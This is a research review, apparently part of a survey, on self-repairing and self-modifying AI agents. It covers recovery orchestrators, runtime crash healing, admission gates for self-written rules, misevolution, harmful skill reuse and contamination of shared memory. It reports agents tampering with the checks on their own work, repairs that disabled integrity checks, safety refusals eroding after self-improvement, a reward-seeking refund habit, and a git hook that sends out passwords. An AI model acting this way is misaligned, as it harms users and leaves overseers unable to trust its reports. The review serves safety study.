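A budget sets separate limits on retries, replanning, tool substitutions, escalations to another model, time and cost. Failed repairs also count against the budget. When it runs out, the system returns a partial answer if that is safe, and otherwise escalates or stops.

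In their main experiment, Babu and Agrawal injected seven kinds of fault into 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools. A deterministic program carried out the tasks without using a language model. Across 9,000 runs, the self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of tasks. Plain retries completed 94.5%, a loop that alternates reasoning and action 94.1%, replanning from scratch 93.8%, and a fixed workflow without any recovery 70.1%.

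The orchestrator might have won simply by trying more often, so a second experiment gave three of the methods equal numbers of recovery attempts:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Replanning from scratch | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Plain retry | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

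Diagnosis therefore matters most when attempts are scarce, though the margin may not carry over to real systems. Plain retries succeeded in 73% of runs with stale context, even though rereading an outdated document doesn't update it. This is probably because the benchmark draws its faults anew for each recovery attempt, so a fault that would normally persist can disappear by chance, which inflates the success rate of plain retries. On the other hand, Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the repairs, which they acknowledge may favour their own system.

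They also made tools return wrong but plausible answers. Without a verifier, between 13% and 18% of completed outputs contained undetected errors. With a verifier, none did. But the verifier used the tasks' own success criteria, and an intake agent has no such criteria to check against when a currency is missing. In a small test with a live model (15 tasks, 90 runs), plain retries, full replanning and self-healing all solved every task, so the test couldn't show whether any of them works better than the others.

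All the simulated tools look things up, check them or calculate, so a retry could waste effort but couldn't repeat a payment. Babu and Agrawal recommend idempotency checks and possibly human confirmation for purchases and other irreversible calls, but they didn't test either safeguard.

### How often agents recover by themselves

An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it without any special recovery system. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often this happens in recorded runs. Most of the runs came from OSWorld, a benchmark of browser and desktop tasks, with agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

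In one web task, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

Two language models independently labelled where each error began, whether the agent recognised it, and whether the agent recovered. Three researchers then checked every label. They could not see each other's judgements, but they could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run again and settled the labels by discussion.

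The agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in the OSWorld tasks, taking a median of two steps. The other 543 count as unrecovered because the agent had not resolved them by the end of the recorded run, though it might have resolved some with more steps. In a smaller set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%), taking a median of three steps.

The median covers only the errors that agents resolved, so it is a poor guide to how long an operator should wait. Duan and colleagues could time 600 of the 659 recoveries. At least half of those, equal to about a quarter of all 1,202 errors, took two steps or fewer, and the slowest took 78. Recovery rates also differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, and a similar gap remained on tasks where all three models made errors.

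Resolving only some errors seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they resolved every error, 18.0% when they resolved some, and 20.6% when they resolved none. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so these figures don't prove that recovery causes success.

The definition of recovery is also rather generous for safety purposes. An error counts as resolved once it no longer obstructs the task, even if the agent has only worked around it. An agent that saves a confidential file in a public folder and then saves it again in the right one could count as recovered while the public copy remains.

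### Retrying with a record of the failure

When a whole attempt fails, many systems start again and give the agent some record of what went wrong. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) compares this with a plain retry on 75 real bugs in Python projects. An agent using gpt-5.4-mini tried each bug six times and failed 181 times. Each failure then got five separate retries from the original files. One retry received no new information, and the other four received, respectively, the transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written from that transcript, an automatic digest of the failing tests, and both the lesson and the digest.

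| What the retry received | Passed the bug's tests | Of these, failed other tests | Passed without failing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Every kind of record did better than a plain retry on the bug's own tests, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of 19. An early look at a smaller sample was misleading. After 46 tasks, the transcript seemed to add a statistically significant 18.6 points, but in the remaining 29 tasks the result was a loss of 5.9 points. Repeating the experiment with the larger gpt-5.4 on 85 failures gave similar gains, with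 even less precision.

An agent given a record also learns that it failed, and that alone might make it try harder. Ye and colleagues therefore ran retries that received only a notice of the failure. For gpt-5.4-mini, 31% of these succeeded, compared with 28% of plain retries and 43% of retries with the transcript. The gap between transcript and notice was significant, but none of the other eleven such comparisons were. The transcript may help mainly by keeping the agent from giving up. In the main experiment, 31% of plain retries ended without changing any source file, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript.

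The two right-hand columns of the table come from a check that Ye and colleagues added after seeing the main results. They ran each successful repair against the project's full set of tests and counted the repairs that failed any test the official fix passes. Repairs by agents that had seen the earlier test results failed such tests more often. Perhaps these agents focused too narrowly on the tests they had seen fail, but this is only a hypothesis, because the numbers are small and some of the extra failures concern formatting or timing. The check does show why a repair that fixes the reported failure still needs testing against cases that nobody reported.

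### Repairing a program while it runs

A more drastic repair changes the memory of a program that has just crashed so that it can continue. This is most attractive for servers. In older versions of vLLM, software for running language models, one malformed image could crash the server and drop every other user's request. In principle, an agent could reject that image and keep the server running.

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such repairs with HealBench, which contains 265 crashes from 18 real Python projects. Each crash is caused by a known bug with an official fix. The test system pauses the program at the crash. An agent can then read the source code, inspect the program's current values and submit code that runs inside the paused program. If the submitted code runs without error, the program continues.

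Tan and colleagues tested four agents with three language models each. With the best combination, Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, the program finished the interrupted operation in 38% of cases and passed the relevant test in 29%. Across all twelve combinations, 545 of 3,180 runs passed.

A repair can pass its test and still do harm. When the browser qutebrowser failed to read a cache file, one repair deleted the file, and the test still passed because it checked only the error message. In another case, an agent responded to a truncated image by turning on a global option in the Pillow image library that accepts such images. The program continued, but the option also made it skip some later integrity checks.

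### The guard and its errors

HealGuard, from the same study, is meant to stop such effects. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting files, running commands or deciding whether to perform a security check. HealGuard treats every value that the repair writes or changes as untrusted, and checks whether any of them could influence a protected operation. It first analyses the program's code before the program resumes. If that analysis is inconclusive, HealGuard checks again just before the protected operation and blocks the operation unless it can establish that the repair does not influence it.

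Tan and colleagues report that HealGuard flagged 95 of the 545 passing runs (17.4%). Their detailed results suggest that either check alone flags that many, and that applying both rejects 167 runs (31%). A flag means only that a changed value might reach a protected operation, so neither number is a rate of unsafe repairs. The closest figure to such a rate is from a manual review of 265 runs, all by one agent with one model, in which 17 (6.4%) were labelled unsafe.

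That review also shows how often the guard was wrong, as does a set of 684 cases that Tan and colleagues constructed from real repairs:

| Cases | Checks applied | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 684 constructed | First only | 165 of 342 | 12 of 342 |
| 684 constructed | Both | 0 of 342 | 234 of 342 |
| 265 reviewed runs | First only | 10 of 17 | 16 of 248 |
| 265 reviewed runs | Both | 0 of 17 | 49 of 248 |

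The first check alone missed about half of the unsafe cases. With both checks, the guard missed none, but it blocked 68% of the safe constructed cases, and a guard that blocked everything would also miss none. The results on the reviewed runs are more encouraging because the guard let 80% of the safe ones through, but 17 unsafe runs are too few to establish that it rarely misses unsafe repairs. A guard that missed 16% of them would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 17. The constructed cases don't establish this either, because they come from templates built around only 62 real repairs and their labels are provisional.

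Tan and colleagues applied the guard to saved records, so they haven't shown that it would stop a harmful operation in a running program. The guard rejects a repair only after the repair code has run, and nothing undoes the changes that code made. A false alarm can therefore do more than bring back the original crash, which is the only effect Tan and colleagues consider when they call false alarms acceptable. Nothing undoes the changes from attempts that fail halfway either, so an agent that tries three repairs may leave behind changes from all three.

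### Later tasks and other agents

All of these experiments end when the task does. Tan and colleagues ran each crash in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software, and Ye and colleagues restored the original files before each retry. Resetting makes the comparisons fair, but it also removes any changes a repair left behind before they can affect later tasks. On a real server, the Pillow option would stay on for the next user's image. Ye and colleagues also used each lesson only on the bug it came from, so they didn't test whether it would help or mislead an agent on the next bug, which would require experiments on lasting rules.

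None of the experiments included a second agent that relied on the first one's work, but even plain retries can affect other agents. For example, if the supplier database slows down while 200 invoices are waiting and the harness allows five attempts for each, the database may get 1,000 calls instead of 200, and the payment agent's lookups may then fail too.

An agent can also recover quickly but too late to stop another agent from acting on its error. Duan and colleagues' measure counts an intake agent as recovered if it enters the wrong currency and corrects it two steps later, but the payment agent may have read the record and paid the invoice in between.

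## Experiments on lasting changes to one agent

An experiment on a lasting change has to measure whether the change fixes the original failure and how it affects other tasks. A rule that fixes the failure can easily make the agent worse at other tasks.

### Testing a rule before it lasts

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built an admission gate for rules that an agent writes for itself. The system works in four steps:

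1. **Detect.** After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It looks for a stall (ten turns without a new high while the best score is below 0.5) or a fall of more than 0.15 from the best score so far. If it finds either, it examines the latest turn more closely, including the tool calls. Only if it finds a fault there too does it save the session as a test case.
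2. **Notice.** The system writes its finding to a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects what went wrong and writes a rule in plain language, which takes effect provisionally.
4. **Validate.** With the new rule in force, the gate reruns up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two protected cases, and compares the new scores with the old ones.

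The gate promotes the rule if the rule raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on at least one failed case and lowers no score by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. The gate rejects the rule for any such loss, however large the gain.

The protected cases are weaker than their name suggests, because the system saves only sessions in which something failed. Each protected case went wrong in one respect and well in others, and the gate protects the parts that went well.

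Suppose the intake agent fails on a French invoice and proposes the rule "assume euros", which fixes that invoice. If one of the two protected cases is a Swiss invoice whose currency the agent had looked up correctly, the rule would make the agent get it wrong, so the gate rejects the rule. But if only 5% of the stored cases are of this kind, two cases drawn at random will include one about 10% of the time. The gate would promote the rule the other 90% of the time.

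If the gate can't rerun old sessions, or the reruns are inconclusive, it runs a forward trial instead. The trial covers the next three sessions, and the gate promotes the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least 5 percentage points less frequent. This test includes no protected cases. It is also easy to pass, because without earlier data the gate uses a baseline failure rate of 100%, so one session of the three without the failure is enough.

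### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues ran the system with four models on four sets of tasks: everyday apps in AppWorld, command-line work in Terminal-Bench, and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate promoted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay decided 803 of these verdicts:

| Result of the replay | Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed its own failure without a measured loss | Promoted | 420 |
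| Fixed its own failure but damaged a protected case | Rejected | 211 |
| Did not fix its own failure | Rejected | 172 |

The 211 rules in the middle row make up 55% of the 383 rejections decided by replay. A gate that tested only the original failure would have admitted all of them. Of the 631 rules that fixed the failure they were written for, a third damaged something else. This is the best direct evidence so far that a repair which works on its own case is often a bad permanent rule.

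The true proportion could be higher, because two protected cases per round will miss most side effects, or lower, because variation between runs can make a harmless rule look harmful. The gate makes up to 20 comparisons per rule (four standard scores on five sessions). If a harmless rule had a 2% chance of failing each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would fail at least one a third of the time. Some recorded losses, such as a fall of 0.60 in task completion, are too large to explain this way. But Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat any replays to check whether the verdicts would stay the same.

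The scores can also be wrong. During development, the language models that judged the sessions marked agents down for using the system's own read-only tools. This mistake appeared in 14% of the sampled explanations and produced 31 false scores of zero. Clearer instructions reduced the error rate to 0.17% and the number of false zeros to one.

Forward trials produced the remaining 1,503 verdicts, nearly two-thirds of the total, and 824 of the 1,244 promotions. Most of the promoted rules therefore passed only the test that cannot detect side effects. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate promoted all 70 proposed rules.

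### Whether the agents got better

Each agent also did the same tasks without the system, which gives 16 comparisons. The average score was higher with the system in all 16, but only two of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. With GPT-5.6-Terra on AppWorld, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. This score gives partial credit, and the agent fully solved only 5.4% of the tasks at the first attempt, up from 1.8%. With Claude Sonnet 5 on the retail tasks, the score rose from 0.669 to 0.701.

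These gains don't show that the gate itself helps, because the comparison agent had no self-repair and so also lacked the notices and the rules. Running the same system but admitting every rule immediately would isolate the gate's effect. Tayebati and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it. We can't infer its result from the 211 rejected rules, because an agent that kept an early bad rule would then run into different failures and write different rules.

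All runs used a single random seed. The agents also wrote their rules during the same stream of tasks that measured their performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the finished rules would help on new tasks. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the plain agent. Tasks took several times as long, mainly because the agent waited for the evaluation after every turn.

Tayebati and colleagues assume throughout that the agent doesn't try to get around the gate, but this may not hold. In 2025, the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, reported that it had sometimes tampered with the checks on its work. An agent that chooses its own practice tasks can also raise its score without touching the evaluator, by picking easier tasks. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, therefore measures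 progress on tasks that the agent does not select.

### Good rules that add up to a worse agent

A gate that tests rules one at a time can still let the whole set deteriorate. Tayebati and colleagues divided some of their runs into quarters and measured the advantage over the plain agent in each. These are the results for two models on AppWorld:

| Part of the run | Advantage with GPT-5.6-Luna | Advantage with GPT-5.6-Terra |
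|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +0.017 | +0.031 |
| Second quarter | +0.009 | +0.001 |
| Third quarter | +0.006 | +0.040 |
| Fourth quarter | −0.016 | +0.018 |
| Active rules, first to last quarter | 13 to 70 | 10 to 47 |

With GPT-5.6-Luna, the advantage turned into a disadvantage as the rules accumulated, although each had passed the gate. The agent's input per turn also rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the plain agent. The growing collection may have distracted the model, or some rules may have contradicted each other. For example, "assume euros" and "leave the currency blank if the supplier is new" can each pass a test alone, but an agent with both has no way to choose between them when the supplier is new. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

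This is one of five configurations with such measurements. The decline has a p-value of 0.02, but five independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 10% of the time. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the number of rules nearly quintupled without a clear decline, and on both parts of τ²-bench the advantage grew with the number of rules. Accumulating rules can plausibly do harm, but the evidence that it did so here is modest.

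The system has a second check meant for this problem, which reruns all the stored cases with every active rule in force, but it could not have caught this decline. It covers only sessions that the system saved after a failure. It also looks for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, while the decline consisted of smaller losses spread over many tasks. Finally, a rerun may not use the same rules the agent would look up in a live task.

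### Testing a lesson where it might not apply

A gate finds more side effects if it looks for them in likely places. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first examined what happens when an agent writes a free-form lesson after each task and keeps it. They tested every lesson on four groups of cases. For "assume euros", these could be:

| Group | Example | What the lesson should do |
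|---|---|---|
| Source | The French invoice that prompted the lesson | Help |
| Near transfer | Another French invoice without a currency | Help |
| Boundary | A Swiss invoice without a currency | Not apply |
| Archive | An invoice in dollars that the agent already handled correctly | Change nothing |

Many lessons helped on near-transfer cases but did harm on boundary cases. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors built up when the agent kept every lesson that had helped on its source task. But many harmful lessons contained a sound rule that applied too widely, and narrowing them preserved much of the benefit. For example, "Assume euros if this supplier's last ten invoices were in euros" would still fix the French invoice without affecting the Swiss one.

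Their admission gate builds on these findings. The agent must state each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how to verify that result. The gate applies the lesson temporarily and then admits it, rejects it or has it narrowed once and retested. It uses many more cases than the gate of Tayebati and colleagues:

| | Tayebati and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
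|---|---|---|
| Cases the change should improve | Up to 3 | 8 |
| Cases designed to expose overgeneralisation | None | 16 |
| Cases that should stay as good as before | Up to 2 | 16 |
| Required gain | 0.05 on one case | 0.03 on average |
| Tolerated harm | No loss of 0.05 or more on any score | Failures on at most 5% of the designed cases, and an average loss of at most 0.01 on earlier successes |
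| If a useful change does harm | Reject it | Try once to narrow it |

With 16 designed cases, one consistent failure is 6.25% of the total, which is enough to block a lesson. The larger archive also helps. If 5% of earlier successes would expose the fault in "assume euros", a random sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10% for a sample of two.

In one run, the gate admitted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Of the lessons it rejected, 101 had shown a sufficient gain on the cases they were meant to improve. Those 101 failed on an average of 22.8% of the designed cases, compared with 1.3% for the admitted lessons. The 1.3% figure is biased low because the gate used the same cases to select the lessons.

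A fairer test is to remove one part of the gate at a time. Removing the designed cases raised the share of admitted lessons that turned out harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%, and lowered the agent's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, from 39.8% to 37.4%. Tang and colleagues also compare their agent with many published ones and report better results, but several of those agents use different underlying models, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the gate.

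The method needs a reliable way to tell whether a case went well. When Tang and colleagues had a language model judge the results instead of checking them with a program, success on WebArena fell to 36.7%, below the rate without the designed cases. Lessons about coding and mathematics carried less risk than lessons about apps or long-term memory, probably because tests and exact answers are easier to check. An invoice is harder to check, since the supplier may not complain about a wrong currency until weeks after the payment.

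### Failures that never trigger a repair

A failure has to be detected before an agent can repair it. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested what happens when agents have to provide for detection themselves. Each agent writes a program that does a task without calling a model at every step, and improves it over several rounds by studying its failures. The program then runs on its own. Under some instructions, the agent also writes runtime checks, which raise an alarm if the conditions the program relies on no longer hold.

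After a program was finished, Cao and colleagues changed its environment, for example by altering the effect of an action or the meaning of a service's reply. They counted the program as failing if its score then fell below half the original. The invoice company's bank might start reading amounts in cents instead of euros. It would accept every transfer without an error, but a supplier owed 4,800 euros would receive 48.

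The main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running gpt-6.1-sol. For comparison, Cao and colleagues tried a one-line rule that raises an alarm if the program succeeds less than half as often as before.

| Task domain | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the one-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
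| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 28 | 89% | The program can't observe success |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

Codex could usually repair the failures its checks had missed. Cao and colleagues called it back after every failure in three of the domains, without telling it what had changed. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, including those of programs without checks, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. Two weaker open models could seldom repair such failures in the server task, so detection was not their only obstacle.

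The checks mostly failed because they examined too little. Cao and colleagues left a program unchanged and added 32 relations between recorded variables to its checks. This removed most of the misses, even when they picked the relations at random. Instructions mattered just as much. In most domains, the standard instructions did not tell the agent that its program would run unattended. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only its checks would call it back, the miss rate for newly written programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models still missed between 84% and 100%.

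For Codex, the gap may therefore have more to do with how people instruct agents than with what agents can do. The failures also aren't very varied, as five of the environment changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest. In AppWorld, Cao and colleagues found too few failures under the two definitions of failure they had fixed in advance, so they chose another after seeing those results. They then registered the new definition and confirmed the finding with 16 new programs.

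For lasting changes, the result means that a rule can be correct when it passes a gate but become wrong when the world changes, and without an alarm nobody will reconsider it. An alarm doesn't guarantee a repair, though. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses matched comparisons to examine when an improvement loop keeps a failure it has already detected, even though a valid alternative exists.

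### Safety loss from ordinary experience

The gates described so far test whether a change damages task performance, but a change can preserve or improve performance and still make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. Most of its experiments involve no attacker during the learning phase.

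In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through ordinary software bugs for three rounds and distilled strategies from them into memory. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful software before it had any memories, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

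This could happen even if none of the strategies mentioned harmful code. A prompt full of advice on completing coding tasks may make the model more inclined to complete the next one. The experiment compares an agent with memories to one without, so it doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave several leading models a record of past cases with feedback, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, followed by a new request. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the company. Without the record, they never chose such an action. However, the researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand to contain a tempting shortcut, so the percentage does not estimate how often models do this in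 practice.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built its own record. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and by round 60 it had begun to offer refunds to get high ratings. This is only one illustrative run, but it shows how a single successful case can produce a lasting bad habit. A gate that used customer ratings as its test would have approved the habit.

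Changes to how an agent works can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues used an optimisation program to redesign a coding agent's workflow for better results on harmless programming problems. The best design made three independent attempts at each problem, then selected the most complete answer or combined answers. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The repeated attempts account for most of this drop. If each attempt is independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three are refused only 4.8% of the time, and the new workflow selects a full answer over a refusal.

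The result was less clear for agents that write their own tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, the agent could build a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it for a second one with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Averaged over eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of these unsafe cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might well make the same mistakes, so reuse is not necessarily the cause.

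### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

Experience can also include deliberately harmful tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied whether an agent that completes such a task will later repeat the harm unasked. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project. The hook sends local configuration files, which may contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves this as the standard way to set up a project. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs a hook that sends the files out again.

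Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. An attacker writes nine of the first 18 tasks, the other nine are related but harmless, and the last three are harmless tasks in a new session. They erase everything between tasks except the agent's library of skills, so any harm that the agent would not have done with an empty library must come from a skill. They tested four agents, all running the same model, with several methods for learning skills, which made 21 combinations:

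| Step | Combinations in which it happened |
|---|---|
| The agent saved an unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| It retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 of 21 |
| It did harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

The rate of harm depended heavily on the learning method. Every agent that used EvoSkill did harm in 25% to 31% of the new-session tasks. Agents that used SkillOpt did none, partly because they seldom retrieved the unsafe skills they had saved. Learning skills also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a developer who looked only at performance would have had reason to keep most of these methods.

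It is uncertain how much of the harm depends on the attacker. When Mao and colleagues replaced the attacker's tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which suggests that ordinary practice is nearly harmless. But in a separate experiment on two of the combinations, harm was 16.0% without any malicious tasks, which suggests otherwise, at least for some agents. Malicious tasks clearly increased harm in both experiments. In the second, harm rose to 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks and to 41.3% after all nine.

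They also tested defences on one of the agents using two learning methods, for a total of 150 new-session tasks per defence. Their own system, SafeEvolve, checks a skill both when the agent writes it and when a later task retrieves it. It can delete or narrow unsafe steps but never adds text. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a trimmed skill still works.

| Defence | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
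|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing security tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| Same controls as SafeEvolve, using only performance data | 8.0% | 72.0% |

Harm fell with every defence, but the first three differ by only one or two tasks out of 150, so they are about equally safe on this evidence. SecureClaw did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. The version in the last row, which ignored safety and kept only useful skills, removed more than half of the harm and completed the most tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a smaller and better library, with the safety checks removing some of the remaining harm.

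### Changes to the model's weights

An agent that retrains its own model can also become less safe, and the change leaves no text that an operator could find and delete. Shao and colleagues examined SEAgent, which is a different system from SE-Agent. It learns to operate a computer by updating its model's weights as it practises on tasks, which it makes harder as it improves.

After this training, the model was less safe in most categories of RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. It carried out harmful instructions that the original model had refused and clicked on phishing sites that the original had avoided.

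Shao and colleagues tracked models that invented coding problems and trained themselves on them for 200 steps, and tested the models with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually during training, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation. It fell even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful, so filtering the data would not have prevented the decline. For one of the models, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. Restoring the old weights would bring back the original behaviour, but the model would lose any useful skills it had learned since.

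## Experiments on memory shared by several agents

A full test of self-repair in shared memory would let one agent fail, have it write its repair into the store, and then measure how other agents use that entry on their own tasks. None of the experiments below does all three. In most of them, the researchers supplied the entries or agents saved successful work. The results show how entries in shared memory help or harm other agents, but they are weaker evidence about how often an agent's own repair would do so.

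### What agents gain from each other's work

Without a common store, agents keep solving problems that other agents have already solved. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built such a store for more than 30 agents running on different language models. In psychology, transactive memory is the way people in a group rely on each other to know different things.

The store holds pieces of successful runs instead of written rules. For each step of a run, the system saves that step and the next four, and files them under the situation the agent faced at the first of those steps. An agent with a new task can search for the situation most like its own and read what another agent did next.

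The tests used 274 household tasks from the text-based simulation ALFWorld and 88 website tasks from WebArena. None of these tasks had contributed to the store.

| | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: steps | WebArena: success | WebArena: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared memory | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Search by similarity | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Search plus a learned ranking | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

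The ranking in the last row comes from a small model trained to predict which pieces will help. Kim and colleagues tried three such models, and the row gives the best result for each benchmark, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. On ALFWorld, all three models beat plain search. On WebArena, the gain was two tasks out of 88, and one of the models showed no gain. There is therefore good evidence that sharing helps with household tasks, but only weak evidence that it helps with websites.

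Agents reading the shared memory gained about as much from weaker agents' work as from stronger agents' work. Work on other kinds of task could also help, depending on the domain. When agents on ALFWorld could read only pieces of memory from a different type of task, they still succeeded 59.9% of the time. On a subset of 47 web tasks, the same restriction cut success from 29.8% to 19.1%.

The retrieval results matter for safety, though the experiment wasn't about safety. Three agents had written 98.6% of the ALFWorld store and the other 31 had written 1.4%, yet entries by those 31 made up 31.8% of what agents retrieved. Search finds rare entries when they fit the situation, and presumably it would find rare wrong entries the same way. The share of bad entries in a store is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will read them.

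Kim and colleagues' experiment had easier conditions than self-repair does. Their system stored a run only if the benchmark confirmed that it had succeeded, and nobody contributed malicious entries. The invoice company has no such confirmation when the intake agent fills in a missing currency. A repair also always starts from a failure, while their system stored no failed runs.

### A bias that travels through memory

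Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether a flaw in one agent's work can reach another agent through memory. The main flaw was a preference for long answers, and the experiment went like this:

1. An agent writes four answers to each of several open-ended questions. An evaluator that favours long answers picks one of the four.
2. The chosen answers go into a memory store. A second store holds answers that an unbiased evaluator picked.
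3. Another agent retrieves entries from one of the stores and answers new questions.
4. Liu scores the new answers and measures how far apart the scores lie for the two stores. A distance of zero means that the choice of store made no difference.

With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) when the store kept the answers without losing information, and 2.03 (0.10 to 3.30) when a language model merged and summarised them first. For two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was 0.00. The comparison of models used only six test questions, with three repetitions for the DeepSeek models and one for Claude.

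Summarising probably helped because shortening text removes a bias towards length. It would not help with "assume euros", which is already only two words long.

The second flaw was a preference for answers that appeal to authority with phrases such as "studies show". The abstract gives a distance of 11.45 for this bias, but that number comes from a single exploratory run that Liu could not reproduce. The distance was 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs.

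The positive result is also open to doubt. The biased answers that went into memory averaged 298 words and the unbiased ones 290, a difference of less than 3%. Liu reports running the models at a temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the four candidates may hardly have differed. It is also unclear what 13.18 measures. Unbiased evaluator scores run from 0 to 1, so no distance between them could exceed 1. If the unit is words, the effect is under 5% of the length of a typical answer.

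The repeated distances of exactly zero also need to be read with caution. They could mean that the models resisted the bias, or that the two stores contained much the same answers. In some of the authority runs, the candidate answers all scored about the same however many appeals to authority they contained, so the evaluator had little basis for choosing between them. Liu suggests that moving to a newer model may be the simplest protection, but the evidence for this covers only one kind of bias and six questions.

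Liu also varied the share of biased entries in the store. The distance for length rose from 1.2 when 20% of entries were biased to 9.7 when all of them were. Liu describes this as "no observed safe threshold", which means only that the lowest share tested had an effect. Even that is uncertain. A distance can't be negative, so two unbiased stores would probably also differ a little, and Liu gives no figure for that case. Elsewhere in the study, comparisons that look much like the main one gave 6.8 and 9.7, a gap of 2.9, so 1.2 could easily be noise.

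The untested range below 20% matters most for a mistaken repair. If an agent retrieves five entries at random, it gets at least one biased entry 67% of the time when 20% of the store is biased, and 5% of the time when 1% is. A single entry like "assume euros" would be a tiny share of most stores, but an agent with a currency problem searches for relevant entries, so it is more likely to retrieve that one than it would be at random.

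### Summaries that hide where they came from

A summary can easily shorten a text, but other properties of the text may survive in a less visible form. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated online discussions. They created two versions of each discussion, telling the first agent to reply with hostility in one and constructively in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions, and each read the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

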